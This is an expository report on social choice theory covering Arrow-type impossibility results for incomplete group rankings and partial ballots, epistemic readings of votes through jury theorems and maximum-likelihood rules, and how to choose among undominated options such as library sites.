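The oligarchy is the smallest decisive set. To see why each member has a veto, suppose that some members rank x above y and the others rank y above x. Add a third option w, and let the first members rank x, then w, then y, and the others y, then x, then w. Let everyone outside the oligarchy rank w above y. All the members rank x above w, so the group does too. If the group ranked y above x or level with it, it would also rank y above w. But the only people who rank y above w are the members who rank y above x, so they would be decisive by themselves, and the oligarchy would not be the smallest decisive set.

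An oligarchy can be as small as one voter, who is then a dictator, or as large as the whole electorate. Weymark shows that the Pareto rule, which ranks few pairs, is the only rule of this kind that treats all voters alike and satisfies a slightly stronger unanimity condition. Under that condition, the group ranks x above y if nobody prefers y and somebody prefers x.

Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a nearly complete group ranking. The trade-off is steep. If each of the n members of the oligarchy is equally likely to rank x above y or y above x, independently of the others, then they all agree, and the group ranks the pair, with probability 2^(1−n). That is 1/2 for two members and 1/16 for five.

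| Members of the oligarchy | Share of pairs that the group ranks |
|---|---|
| 1 | all |
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 |

Real voters agree more than this, but even if each member independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring x to y, an oligarchy of ten puts x above y only about 35 percent of the time, and an oligarchy of 100 almost never does. A group that allows gaps in its ranking can thus avoid cycles and dictators, but only by leaving most disagreements unresolved.

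Allan Gibbard had found a similar result in 1969. He kept the group ranking complete but required only its strict preferences to be transitive, not its ties. This also gives an oligarchy, but when two of its members disagree about x and y, the group treats the options as tied rather than unranked. Weymark notes that if no voter is indifferent between any two options, the same options are undominated under both approaches.

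### When a gap in a ballot works as a veto

Weymark assumes that every voter submits a complete ballot. Eisermann lets voters leave pairs unranked too, and finds that this changes very little. If a rule for complete ballots satisfies unanimity and independence, and allows gaps in the group ranking, it extends to partial ballots in exactly one way. There is again a smallest decisive set, and each of its members has a veto.

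A member of this set also blocks a comparison by not making it, because the group can hold x at least as good as y only if she does. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and voter 4 still says only that b is above c. Nobody ranks anything above a, but the Pareto rule leaves a unranked because voter 4 has not compared it with b or c. A voter who submits a blank ballot stops the group from ranking anything. Heitzig expects undecided voters to want the opposite, which is to leave the choice to others.

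Suppose the group ranks x above y whenever some voter does and no voter ranks y above x. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) gives an example in which this rule produces an intransitive ranking. One voter ranks only x above y, and another ranks only y above z. The group then ranks x above y and y above z, but not x above z, because no voter has compared x with z. Adding x above z would restore transitivity, but independence would then require the group to rank x above z whenever no voter compares them. If the voters had instead ranked z above y and y above x, the same reasoning would require the group to rank z above x in those same cases.

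Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, tries a milder repair. The group ranks x above y if all voters but one do, and the remaining voter doesn't prefer y. One undecided person then can't block everyone else. Sakamoto proves that even this can produce cycles. Two voters and four options are enough:

| Voter | Comparisons on the ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | x above y, z above w |
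| 2 | w above x, y above z |

On each of these four pairs, one voter has a preference and the other is undecided. The group must therefore rank w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w.

The problem is less serious for ordinary elections because such a cycle needs at least twice as many options as voters. Each voter must leave at least two of the cycle's links unranked, since transitivity would make a voter who left out only one rank that pair the other way, and at most one voter can leave out each link. A hundred voters choosing among five candidates therefore can't produce such a cycle.

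### Requiring the group to rank something

If vetoes are unavoidable, a group might at least require its ranking to compare one or more pairs of options, whatever the ballots. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, calls this minimal comparability and proves that no normatively desirable rule satisfies it.

Weymark's theorem helps to explain why such a weak requirement leads to dictatorship. If two members of an oligarchy submit exactly opposite rankings, the group leaves every pair unranked. A rule that always ranks at least one pair can therefore have only one member in its oligarchy, and that member is a dictator.

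Other limits on gaps give similar results. Fishburn (1974), in *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom*, had already relaxed completeness by fixing in advance which pairs the group must rank, and his conditions still produce a dictator. Cato (2020), in *Incompleteness, regularity, and collective preference*, proves impossibility results for three other limits. Giving up unanimity doesn't help much either. Holliday and Kelley, in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice without the Pareto principle*, show that if the rule doesn't fix the order of any pair in advance, limits on gaps again lead to either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", whose preferences the group always reverses.

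Pini and colleagues studied a stronger requirement, which is natural for groups that need a clear winner. Both voters and the group may leave pairs unranked, but the group's ranking must have either a single top option or top options that are all tied, or else the same must hold at the bottom. For example, the group may rank a above both b and c and leave b and c unranked. It may not rank b above c and leave a unranked against both, because then a and b are unranked at the top and a and c are unranked at the bottom. They prove that under this requirement, with two or more voters and three or more options, unanimity and independence imply that there is a weak dictator.

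Their proof looks for a pivotal voter. Here it is for a group ranking without gaps at the bottom:

1. Suppose every voter puts b either first or last. Then the group can't put b between two others, say below a and above c. If it did, every voter could move c above a without moving b. Unanimity would put c above a, but independence would keep a above b and b above c.
2. Start with b last on every ballot, so that the group puts it last too. Let the voters move b to first place one at a time. At some point, one voter's move lifts b off the bottom of the group ranking.
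3. Now let this pivotal voter rank a, b, c, with b still first for the voters before her and last for those after her. On a and b, the ballots are as they were just before her move, so the group ranks a above b. On b and c, they are as they were just after it, so the group doesn't rank c above b.
4. The group can't rank c above a, because c would then be above b as well. It therefore never contradicts the pivotal voter on a and c.

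Similar steps cover the pairs that include b.

The restriction does more than the theorem states. Weymark and Eisermann found voters with a veto without restricting the group ranking. With the restriction, there can be only one such voter, because two with opposite ballots would leave every pair unranked, including at the top and bottom. Endriss and Grandi use a slightly stronger version of independence to prove that there must be a full dictator if the voters' ballots satisfy the same restriction. They also point out that the focus on the top or the bottom is somewhat arbitrary, since requiring at least one comparison would give the same result.

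If voters can leave any pairs unranked, even a dictatorship violates Pini and colleagues' restriction. By Eisermann's result, the group leaves unranked every pair that the dictator does. If she submits a blank ballot, the group ranking must also be blank, which the restriction forbids.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, find a way around Arrow's impossibility, but only by giving up transitivity. They require that, for each voter, there is some case in which she prefers x to y but the group holds y at least as good as x. If the group ranking is complete, this is Arrow's condition that there is no dictator. If the ranking may have gaps, the condition is stronger, and the Pareto rule fails it. Instead of transitivity, they require only that the group's comparisons never form a cycle containing a strict preference. If there are at least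 as many options as voters, even this weaker requirement is incompatible with their other conditions, which include a version of independence.

If there are more voters than options, however, the group can rank x above y whenever all voters but one do, without creating cycles. With three options, for example, a cycle would have three pairs and at most one dissenter on each. With four or more voters, at least one would then agree with the whole cycle, which is impossible because ballots are transitive. By the same reasoning, a group choosing among three options can avoid cycles by requiring a majority of more than two thirds.

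The gaps can then make the group's ranking intransitive. Suppose one voter ranks z, x, y, another ranks y, z, x, and two rank x, y, z. Three of the four rank x above y, and three rank y above z, but only two rank x above z. The group therefore ranks x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked.

### Complete group rankings from partial ballots

Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, study the opposite case, in which the ballots may have gaps but the group ranking may not. They require a complete group ranking because the group eventually has to choose, and might have to do so from any subset of the options. Someone who expects the group to choose only once may find this less convincing.

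The group ranking can't always be identical to the dictator's ballot in this setting, because her ballot may have gaps. Puppe and Tasnádi therefore count a voter as a dictator if the group adopts every comparison she makes. Under Arrow's original assumptions, following one person's ranking satisfies both unanimity and independence. With gaps in the ballots, even a dictatorship violates independence:

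1. The dictator submits a blank ballot. The rule still has to return a complete ranking, say a, b, c.
2. She now ranks c above a and leaves the other pairs unranked. Nobody else changes anything.
3. No voter has changed her position on a and b, so independence keeps a above b. For the same reason, it keeps b above c.
4. By transitivity, a is above c. But the dictator ranks c above a.

Suppose voter 4 is the dictator, and the rule fills her gaps by majority vote among voters 1, 2 and 3. Those three prefer a to b and a to c by 2 to 1, and b to c by 3 to 0, so if she submits a blank ballot, the group ranking is a, b, c. If she instead says only that c is above a, the group must move either b above a or c above b to avoid a cycle. Either change reverses a comparison on which nobody's ballot has changed.

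Ties don't cause this problem, because a second voter can decide the pairs the dictator is indifferent between, and a third can decide any that remain. Eisermann shows that with complete ballots and a complete group ranking, every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence is a hierarchy of this kind. This works because the dictator's ties sort the options into tiers, and the next voter orders each tier separately. Gaps don't form tiers, so filling them from a second ballot can produce a cycle. If the dictator ranks only b above c, and the next voter ranks c first, then a, then b, the result puts b above c, c above a, and a above b.

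Dictatorships are the only possible rules under complete ballots, so Puppe and Tasnádi conclude that no rule works when ballots may have gaps. But this conclusion depends on how the independence condition treats gaps. They first use a strong version, under which the group's decision to rank a above b depends only on which voters rank a above b. This version treats a voter who leaves the pair unranked like one who ranks b above a. It also guarantees that a dictator on complete ballots remains a dictator on partial ones, and the argument above then rules her out.

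They think a weaker version is more appropriate, which lets the rule distinguish undecided voters from opponents. Under this version, a rule can follow voter 1 on all complete ballots without always following her on partial ones. Their example has two voters, and allows all complete ballots plus seven combinations that contain gaps. Here are two of the seven:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Group ranking |
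|---|---|---|---|
| Before | b above c | b above a | c, b, a |
| After | b above c | c, b, a | b, c, a |

The rule satisfies unanimity and the weaker independence condition and has no dictator, but it can respond perversely to added support for an alternative. At first the group ranks c above b, although voter 1 disagrees and voter 2 has no opinion. When voter 2 adds a ranking of c above b, the group switches to ranking b above c.

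A condition called information monotonicity applies when the group ranks x above y and a voter who had left the two unranked now ranks x above y as well. It requires the group to keep x above y.

Adding this condition restores the impossibility. Suppose that voter h is a dictator on complete ballots, but that on some partial ballots she ranks a above b while the group ranks b above a. Let each voter who hasn't compared a and b now rank b above a, one after another. By information monotonicity, the group keeps b above a. Every voter has now compared the pair, so by independence, filling in the rest of their ballots doesn't change how the group ranks a and b. The group then contradicts h on complete ballots, which is impossible. So h is a dictator on partial ballots too, and the four steps above show that this violates independence.

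The proof also covers ballots on which each voter ranks only the options she knows. It does not require blank ballots or every kind of partial ranking.

### Electing winners instead of ranking everything

Two other classic theorems concern rules that elect a winner from complete ballots over at least three options. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such a rule must be dictatorial if it satisfies unanimity and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a winner keeps winning when ballots change, as long as no voter moves it down relative to any other option. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that such a rule must also be dictatorial if every option can win and no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.

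Pini and colleagues prove counterparts of both theorems for partial ballots and rules that may elect several winners. Each counterpart implies that there is a weak dictator, which here means a voter who always has at least one of her top options among the winners.

This conclusion is much milder than a dictatorship. For example, the rule that elects every option at the top of some ballot satisfies unanimity and monotonicity and has no dictator, but every voter is a weak dictator. In the four-voter example, it elects a and b. As with the Pareto rule, nobody's preferences are overridden because the rule does not decide between them.

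### Restricting the ballots

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop the unrestricted domain. Amartya Sen found that majority voting on complete ballots produces no cycles under a condition called value restriction. In every set of three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. In a majority cycle among three options, each option takes each place on some ballot.

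Pini and colleagues extend the condition to partial ballots by requiring it to hold however the voters complete them. Their majority rule ranks x above y only when more than half of all voters do. Under their condition, this rule always gives a transitive group ranking. It also satisfies unanimity and independence and has no weak dictators.

The four ballots in the running example meet the condition, because b is not last in any completion. The only absolute majority is for b over c, so the group leaves a unranked. If a fifth voter joins with the ballot a, b, c, then a beats both b and c with 3 votes out of 5, and the group ranking is a, b, c. The Pareto rule would still rank only b above c. Majority voting can therefore rank many more pairs than the Pareto rule if the voters' preferences are similar enough.

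The condition fails when there are too many gaps, and three blank ballots are enough, because the voters could complete them as the three rankings of a majority cycle. Pini and colleagues also give a condition for very sparse ballots. Majority voting works if no voter ranks three options in a chain and the voters who compare one option with two others either all rank it above both or all rank it below both. Majorities then cannot rank x above y and y above z, because at least one voter would belong to both majorities and would have ranked x, y, z in a chain.

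Puppe and Tasnádi look for restrictions on ballots that allow a complete group ranking. A Condorcet domain is a collection of possible ballots on which majority voting never produces a cycle. Single-peaked rankings of options along a line are the best-known example. Puppe and Tasnádi call a collection of partial ballots an extended Condorcet domain if some fixed method of completing the ballots always leads to a transitive majority ranking. A group with an odd number of voters can then get a complete ranking by completing every ballot with that method and taking a majority vote on each pair.

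This treats all voters alike and satisfies unanimity and information monotonicity. It satisfies independence only for pairs that every voter has compared, because the recipe may fill a gap on one pair differently when a voter's other comparisons change. Restricting the complete ballots is essential, because if voters could submit any complete ranking and fill any gap either way, only dictatorships would again satisfy unanimity, information monotonicity and even this limited independence.

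The group ranking now depends on the recipe as well as on the ballots. Suppose voter 2 is left out, so that the number of voters is odd, and the options lie on a line in the order a, b, c. Voter 1 ranks a, b, c, voter 3 ranks b, c, a, and voter 4 ranks only b above c. All three possible completions of voter 4's ballot are single-peaked. A recipe that puts an unranked option as high as possible completes her ballot as a, b, c, and the group ranking is then a, b, c. A recipe that puts it as low as possible completes her ballot as b, c, a, and the group ranking is then b, c, a. Both group rankings are complete and transitive, but a is first in one and last in the other.

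## Is an undetermined result different from a wrong one?

Two committees with identical partial ballots can reach opposite group rankings by filling in the gaps differently. Whether either has made a mistake depends on why the gaps exist and what the vote is for.

### Ties, gaps and errors

Four situations can look alike when people argue about who should have won. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether more information about the voters would settle the result and whether there is a standard that the group's choice could violate. The table applies both questions to the Borda count in the four-voter example.

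| State | Example | Would more information settle it? | Could a choice violate a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Voter 4 stays at home, and a and b have 4 points each | No, the count is already complete | Choosing c would; choosing a or b would not |
| Epistemic indeterminacy | Voter 4 has a full ranking but reports only "b above c" | Yes | Yes, the result of the four complete rankings |
| Preference indeterminacy | Voter 4 has no ranking of a against b or c | No | Choosing c would; choosing a or b would not |
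| Error | Voter 4's full ranking is a, b, c, and the group elects b | It would expose the mistake | Yes, and the group has violated it |

A tie and a preference gap get the same answers, but a new vote affects them differently. If voter 4 stays at home, one extra ballot that ranks a, b, c breaks the tie, and a wins 6 to 5. If voter 4 votes but doesn't rank a, the same extra ballot leaves the result undetermined. Option a wins 8 to 6 if we complete her ballot as a, b, c, but b wins 7 to 6 if we complete it as b, c, a. This is the small-improvement argument applied to a group. Any extra support for one option breaks a tie because the two options have equal support, but a gap leaves no exact amounts of support to compare.

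Error describes a choice, while the other three states describe the ballots, so a group can be in error and in one of the other states at once. If voter 4 privately ranks a above b above c and the counters elect b without asking her, the ballots leave the result undetermined and the choice of b is also wrong.

### Why choosing between a and b need not be an error

The difference between the two kinds of indeterminacy rests on a short argument.

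1. A result is wrong only if some standard picks out a different result.
2. If voter 4 has a complete ranking that she hasn't reported, the Borda count applied to all four complete rankings picks out one winner. This is a standard even if nobody is able to apply it.
3. If voter 4 has no preference between a and the other options, none of her three completions is her true ranking. There is then no true set of complete ballots to count.
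4. The four ballots and the Borda count contain no other standard that favours a over b, or b over a.
5. So if voter 4's gap is real, the group makes no error by choosing a and none by choosing b.

The conclusion is conditional, and the counters may not know whether the condition holds. If they see only "b above c" and elect b, their choice may be right, wrong or neither.

The argument justifies choosing b, but not every claim the group might make about that choice. "The voters chose b" implies that the voters' preferences and the Borda count together determine b as the winner, which is false if voter 4's gap is real. It would be accurate to say that the votes did not decide between a and b, and the chair chose b.

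Voter 4 might make up her mind a week after the group has elected a. If she now ranks b above a, a new count would elect b. Electing a was still not an error if she had no ranking at the time of the vote, because her preference is new. But if she already ranked b above a and hadn't reported it, the group elected the wrong option.

### Objections

A group can create a standard of correctness by adopting a rule for partial ballots. If it has agreed to use the partial Borda count, under which b beats a by 11 to 10, then b has won, and an official who declares a the winner is mistaken, even if voter 4's gap is real. This is consistent with step 4, which concerns only the ordinary Borda count.

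Under this standard, however, a result can be wrong only if officials misapply the rule. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, describes a similar move in the history of measurement. Chemists who couldn't check a thermometer independently could define the temperature as whatever it showed, which would make the thermometer infallible. If every voting rule is correct in this way, the partial Borda count correctly elects b and the uniform plurality rule correctly elects a from the same ballots, so this kind of correctness gives a group no reason to prefer either rule.

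Political philosophers have a more modest version of the objection. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* contrasts accounts on which a decision's legitimacy depends partly on reaching an independently correct outcome with accounts on which it depends on the process. On a procedural account, voter 4 may have good reason to accept b because the group reached it fairly, but that is not a reason to think that the voters as a group preferred b to a.

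Some philosophers hold that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find. If they are right, and voter 4 leaves a unranked because "better" is vague, one of her completions is the true one, but no question could reveal which. Electing a might then be an undetectable error. This is consistent with the argument, since step 3 applies only if there is no such hidden fact. On Broome's account, by contrast, no single sharpening of "better" is the true one. "Option a is the Borda winner" is true if we complete voter 4's ballot as a, b, c and false on her other two completions, so it is indefinite whether electing a is an error. "Option c is not the winner" is true on all three, so it is definitely true.

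A third worry is that an official could try to use this argument to defend any result, since any large electorate contains someone with a gap. But all four voters rank b above c, so electing c would be a mistake whatever voter 4 thinks about a. Other votes can also make her gap irrelevant. If three more voters rank a first, b second and c third, then a wins on every completion of her ballot, and electing b would violate the Borda count. The partial Borda count also elects a in this case, by 22 to 17. It doesn't use completions, so a still wins even if completions are irrelevant to a voter who will never have a full ranking.

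### When there is a right answer

So far, this report has treated votes as expressions of what people want, and voting as a way to find a compromise. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) contrasts this with a second view, in which some options really are better than others and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones. On this view, the purpose of voting is to find out which options are better.

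Dietrich and List (2026) begin *Collective intelligence through aggregation* with the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report that around 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The ox had a weight before anyone guessed, so a guess or a group's answer could be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), theorems about the reliability of groups apply only to decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect.

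Condorcet proved the first such theorem, for questions with two possible answers. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

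With three or more options, we also need a noise model, which gives the probability of each ballot if a particular answer is true. A maximum-likelihood rule then chooses the answer under which the actual ballots are most probable. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) describes a simple model for rankings, in which the options have one true order and each comparison independently matches it with some probability above one half. Before seeing any comparisons, we treat all orders as equally likely.

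Suppose the four voters are now predicting which of three library sites will draw the most visitors, and each comparison they report is right with probability 0.6. They report ten comparisons: three each from voters 1, 2 and 3, and one from voter 4. If the true order is a, b, c, eight of the ten are right, and the probability of the ballots is proportional to 0.6⁸ × 0.4². Each further comparison that agrees with an order makes that order 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. Here are the results for all six orders:

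| True order | Comparisons that agree with it | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8 | 25.6 | 39.6% |
| b, a, c | 7 | 17.1 | 26.4% |
| b, c, a | 6 | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| a, c, b | 4 | 5.1 | 7.8% |
| c, a, b | 3 | 3.4 | 5.2% |
| c, b, a | 2 | 2.3 | 3.5% |

The most likely order is a, b, c. The chance that a site is the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that begin with it, which is 47 percent for a, 44 percent for b and 9 percent for c. A group that wants the best chance of being right should therefore choose a, but it will be wrong more than half the time.

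Voter 4's gap has a different effect here. It only weakens the group's evidence, because the two comparisons she didn't make add nothing to the calculation. If she had reported a full ranking, the leading site's chance of being best would be higher, at 61 percent for a, b, c, 51 percent for b, a, c and 56 percent for b, c, a. The group can be wrong whether or not she reports a full ranking.

Her one comparison, "b above c", raises b's chance of being the best site from 41 to 44 percent and lowers c's from 12 to 9 percent, while a's stays at exactly 47 percent. If votes are evidence, it is reasonable for "b above c" to help b against a, because the best site has to be better than both of the others. This effect is hard to justify if votes express preferences.

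When votes are evidence about which site is best and two sites come out equally likely, the group can toss a coin but may end up with the worse site. If the votes express preferences instead, neither outcome of a coin toss between tied options would be a mistake.

### The answer depends on how voters go wrong

The reliability of 0.6 was an assumption, and the best choice depends on it. If the comparisons are right 80 percent of the time, a's chance rises to 76 percent. If they are right only 55 percent of the time, b is slightly ahead, by 41 percent to 40. The two are equally likely at a reliability of about 57 percent.

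The type of mistake matters too. Conitzer and Sandholm show that every positional scoring rule is a maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model. In their model, if w is the best option, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives w. Probabilities of independent ballots multiply, so the points add in the exponent, and the option with the most points is the most likely to be best. For the Borda count with three options, this means a voter is twice as likely to rank the best option first as second, and four times as likely to rank it first as last.

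On this model, the first three ballots in the four-voter example make a and b equally likely to be best. To include voter 4's ballot, we add up the probabilities of its three completions. She ranks b above c with probability 7/14 if a is best, 10/14 if b is best and 4/14 if c is best. The final chances of being best are 40 percent for a, 57 percent for b and 3 percent for c, so the group should now choose b, even though the ballots haven't changed.

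Some rules don't fit any model in which votes are independent estimates of the same truth. If two independent sets of ballots both point most strongly to a, then all the ballots together must do so too. The Bucklin rule, which elects the option that needs the fewest top places to appear on more than half the ballots, violates this. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the two groups of voters are:

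- two with a, b, c, d, e and one with b, a, c, d, e
- two with b, d, a, c, e, one with c, e, a, b, d and one with c, a, b, d, e

Option a wins in each group. Among all seven voters, however, b is in the top two on five ballots and a on only four, so b wins. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), scoring rules are the only neutral and continuous rules for choosing winners that can be maximum-likelihood rules.

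The restriction to independent votes is essential. Without it, Conitzer and Sandholm note, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model, such as one that gives probability zero to every set of ballots on which the rule would miss the truth. Such a model simply assumes that the rule is accurate. A noise model supports a voting rule only if we have some independent reason to think that voters make mistakes in the way the model describes.

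### When a gap is evidence

The calculation of 47 percent for a assumed that voter 4's silence about a gave the group no information. But people may skip comparisons for reasons related to which option is correct. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) points out that Condorcet's theorem assumes either that everyone votes or that the decision to vote is independent of which option a person prefers. If 60 of 100 voters correctly favour x over y, but half of those 60 abstain while the other 40 voters all turn out, y wins by 40 to 30.

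Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, extend maximum-likelihood rules to partial ballots. In their model, each pair of options on a ballot independently receives a comparison or a gap, with probabilities that depend on the truth, so a gap can count as evidence. The resulting rules score options pair by pair and include generalizations of the Borda count and Kemeny's method.

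The table shows three ways to read voter 4's gaps, assuming that voters 1, 2 and 3 are right 60 percent of the time.

| Reading of voter 4's gaps | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tell us nothing, and she is right 60% of the time | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| She put all her effort into one comparison, and it is right 80% of the time | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| People skip neighbouring options half the time, and the top and bottom options a quarter of the time | 29% | 59% | 12% |

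In the last row, voter 4 has not compared a with either of the other sites, which is most likely to happen if a is in the middle of the voter's ranking. These missing comparisons make the order b, a, c three times as likely relative to each of the orders a, b, c and b, c, a.

### People who judge less may judge better

Terzopoulou studies the second reading. In her example, a hiring committee has to decide whether two of a candidate's papers are excellent, and it will hire him only if both are. Ann has spent the whole day on the first paper and thinks it is excellent. Bea and Cal have read both papers in the same time and think only the second is excellent. Terzopoulou assumes that the members judge independently, that each is more likely right than wrong, and that someone who judges only one paper is more accurate than someone who judges both.

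If a judge is right with probability p, the odds in favour of her verdict are p to 1 − p. Odds from independent judgments multiply, so their logarithms add, and the best weight for a judgment is log(p/(1 − p)). For each paper, the committee should add up the weights on each side, and a member with no view adds nothing. If Ann is right 80 percent of the time, her verdict has odds of 4 to 1. Bea and Cal are each right 60 percent of the time, so their verdicts have odds of 1.5 to 1 each and 2.25 to 1 together. Ann therefore outweighs the other two, and the committee should judge the first paper excellent. If she is right only 65 percent of the time, her odds are about 1.86 to 1, and Bea and Cal outweigh her.

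Terzopoulou proves that no rule does better than this one, apart from changes to how it breaks ties. Her proof assumes that the committee is as reliable about excellent papers as about the rest. Without that assumption, the best judgment about each paper may not lead to the best decision about the job. In the first case, the papers are 64 and 69 percent likely to be excellent, so the chance that both are is only 44 percent. A committee that cares only about deciding correctly should then reject the candidate, even though it believes each paper is probably excellent.

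Terzopoulou and Endriss found that when ballots express preferences, weighting comparisons by ballot length can let a minority overrule a majority on an isolated pair. Ann likewise outvotes Bea and Cal, but here the committee has a good reason to allow it, because its aim is to find out whether the paper is excellent, not to give each member equal influence.

Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, tested whether short ballots are more reliable on real data. Voters marked every answer they thought might be correct. If people hear a speech and have to name the language, someone who marks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also marks Persian and Turkish. The data came from three sets of questions, about animals, textures and languages, with six or eight possible answers to each question. They measured the reliability of ballots of each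 length by how often an answer picked at random from the marked ones would be correct. In all three sets, this rate fell as the ballots got longer.

They then compared ordinary approval voting with rules that give short ballots more weight. One rule gives each marked answer 1/k points on a ballot with k marks. These are Terzopoulou and Endriss's equal-and-even weights, here justified by evidence. Another rule estimates a voter's reliability from the length of a single ballot. Suppose there are m possible answers, and a voter marks the right one with probability p and leaves each wrong one blank with the same probability. She will mark p + (m − 1)(1 − p) answers on average. If she marks k answers, setting this average equal to k gives an estimate for p of (m − 1 − k)/(m − 2). Her weight is the logarithm of the estimated odds, p/(1 − p), as in Terzopoulou's rule.

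With six possible answers, a voter who marks two has an estimated reliability of 3/4. If she marks three, the estimate is 1/2 and she has no influence. If she marks four, the estimate is 1/4, so her marks count against the answers she chose.

The rule with 1/k points was slightly more accurate than ordinary approval voting, especially with few voters. The rule that estimates reliability was clearly more accurate on animals and languages but no better on textures, perhaps because it has only one ballot per voter to work from. Allouche and colleagues warn that these methods can fail if voters guess a single answer without knowing it, or if many people who know little are confident while the experts are unsure.

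### Results from 2026

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lets voters learn when to abstain. They answer a series of questions, each with two possible answers, and find out after each one whether they were right. This feedback doesn't improve their accuracy, but it helps them estimate it. On the final question, a voter takes part only if she is confident enough that she is right more than half the time. For example, someone who starts with no idea of her reliability and then gets three answers right and two wrong should be about 65 percent confident of this. She votes if the threshold is 50 percent and abstains if it is 75 percent.

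A group can be more accurate when its weaker voters abstain. Suppose one voter is right 80 percent of the time and two others 40 percent of the time. A majority of the three is right only 54 percent of the time, but if the two weak voters abstain, the group is right 80 percent of the time. Karge proves a lower bound on the group's chance of being right and extends Condorcet's large-group result to this setting. The proof relies on independent voters, fixed abilities and feedback after every practice question. People who predict the success of library sites rarely get such feedback, and if they are badly mistaken about their own ability, the more accurate ones may abstain.

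Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to questions with more than two ordered answers, such as the weight of an ox. They assume that voters are independent and equally competent, and that each has a more than 50% chance of not guessing too high and a more than 50% chance of not guessing too low. The chance that the median guess is exactly right then increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

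Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic, because voters often share the same misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is good 80 percent of the time and misleading the other 20 percent, and each voter is right with probability 0.7 when it is good and 0.3 when it is misleading. A single voter is then right 62 percent of the time. A very large group is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its reliability approaches but never exceeds 80 percent. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if voters are more often competent than not, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, but some chance of error remains however large the group gets. Their model also requires each person to judge every question, so it doesn't cover gaps.

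Many votes are partly about facts and partly about preferences. Residents who vote on a library site may disagree about how many people each site would attract and about how much visitor numbers matter compared with cost. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026), which studies how residents' votes can reveal the best way to spend a public budget, assumes that everyone would value the projects the same way if they knew the truth. It suggests studying next the case where people would still disagree after learning the facts. In that case, a voter may leave two sites unranked because she lacks evidence, because she has no preference, or both, and a report on visitor numbers would help only with the lack of evidence.

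### Measuring a rule's accuracy

An accuracy score for a voting rule is the share of cases in which the rule gives the right answer, so researchers need to know the right answers. They can use questions with known answers, as Allouche and colleagues did, or they can delete some comparisons from complete ballots and check whether the rule still elects the same winner, as Ayadi and colleagues did with shortened ballots. The second method measures how well a rule recovers preferences that exist but are missing from the ballots. It doesn't apply to voters whose preferences are themselves incomplete, because they never had a complete ballot for the rule to recover.

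Suppose a researcher tests a rule on 100 elections. In 80 of them there is a necessary winner, and the rule always elects it. In the other 20, real gaps in the voters' preferences leave two or more options open. Counting those 20 as failures would give the rule a score of 80 percent, and counting them as successes would give it 100 percent. Both figures would be misleading, because those 20 elections had no correct winner for the rule to elect. It is better to report that the rule was right in all 80 elections that had a correct winner, and that the other 20 had none.

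Sometimes the correct ranking is itself only partly known. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, study cases such as students each ranking a few of their classmates' exam papers, where the organizers know the correct order of only some pairs. They judge a scoring rule only on those pairs, weighted by importance. In their example, ten people each rank four of seven options, and the known pairs have a total weight of 12. The Borda count correctly orders pairs with a total weight of 7, while the best scoring rule, which gives 4, 4, 1 and 0 points, reaches 10. In experiments with real and simulated rankings, well-known scoring rules ordered almost all of the known pairs correctly.

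Political elections rarely have even a partial answer key. Williams calls this the fundamental problem of evaluation: we need to know that an election was reliable to know that its decision was correct, but we need to know the correct decision to check that the election was reliable. A high score on questions about animals or languages therefore shows that a rule finds the truth when voters make the mistakes people make on those questions. Applying the score to an election requires assuming that the election has a correct answer and that voters go wrong about it in similar ways.

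## Choosing when the group ranking has gaps

Suppose a town is choosing among sites a, b and c for a library. Under the Pareto rule, which follows only unanimous preferences, the group ranks b above c and leaves a unranked against both. This rules out c. Neither a nor b would be a mistake, but the town can't build at both, so it still has to pick one.

### Optimal and maximal options

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that the town already knows enough to choose. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal, or undominated, if no other option is better. Sites a and b are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because the group ranks neither as at least as good as the other.

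Every optimal option is maximal. If the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because an option that nothing beats must be at least as good as everything else. With gaps, there may be no optimal option, but a finite list always contains a maximal one as long as the ranking is transitive. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, since by transitivity it would be better than itself. The list is finite, so the moves must end at an option that nothing beats.

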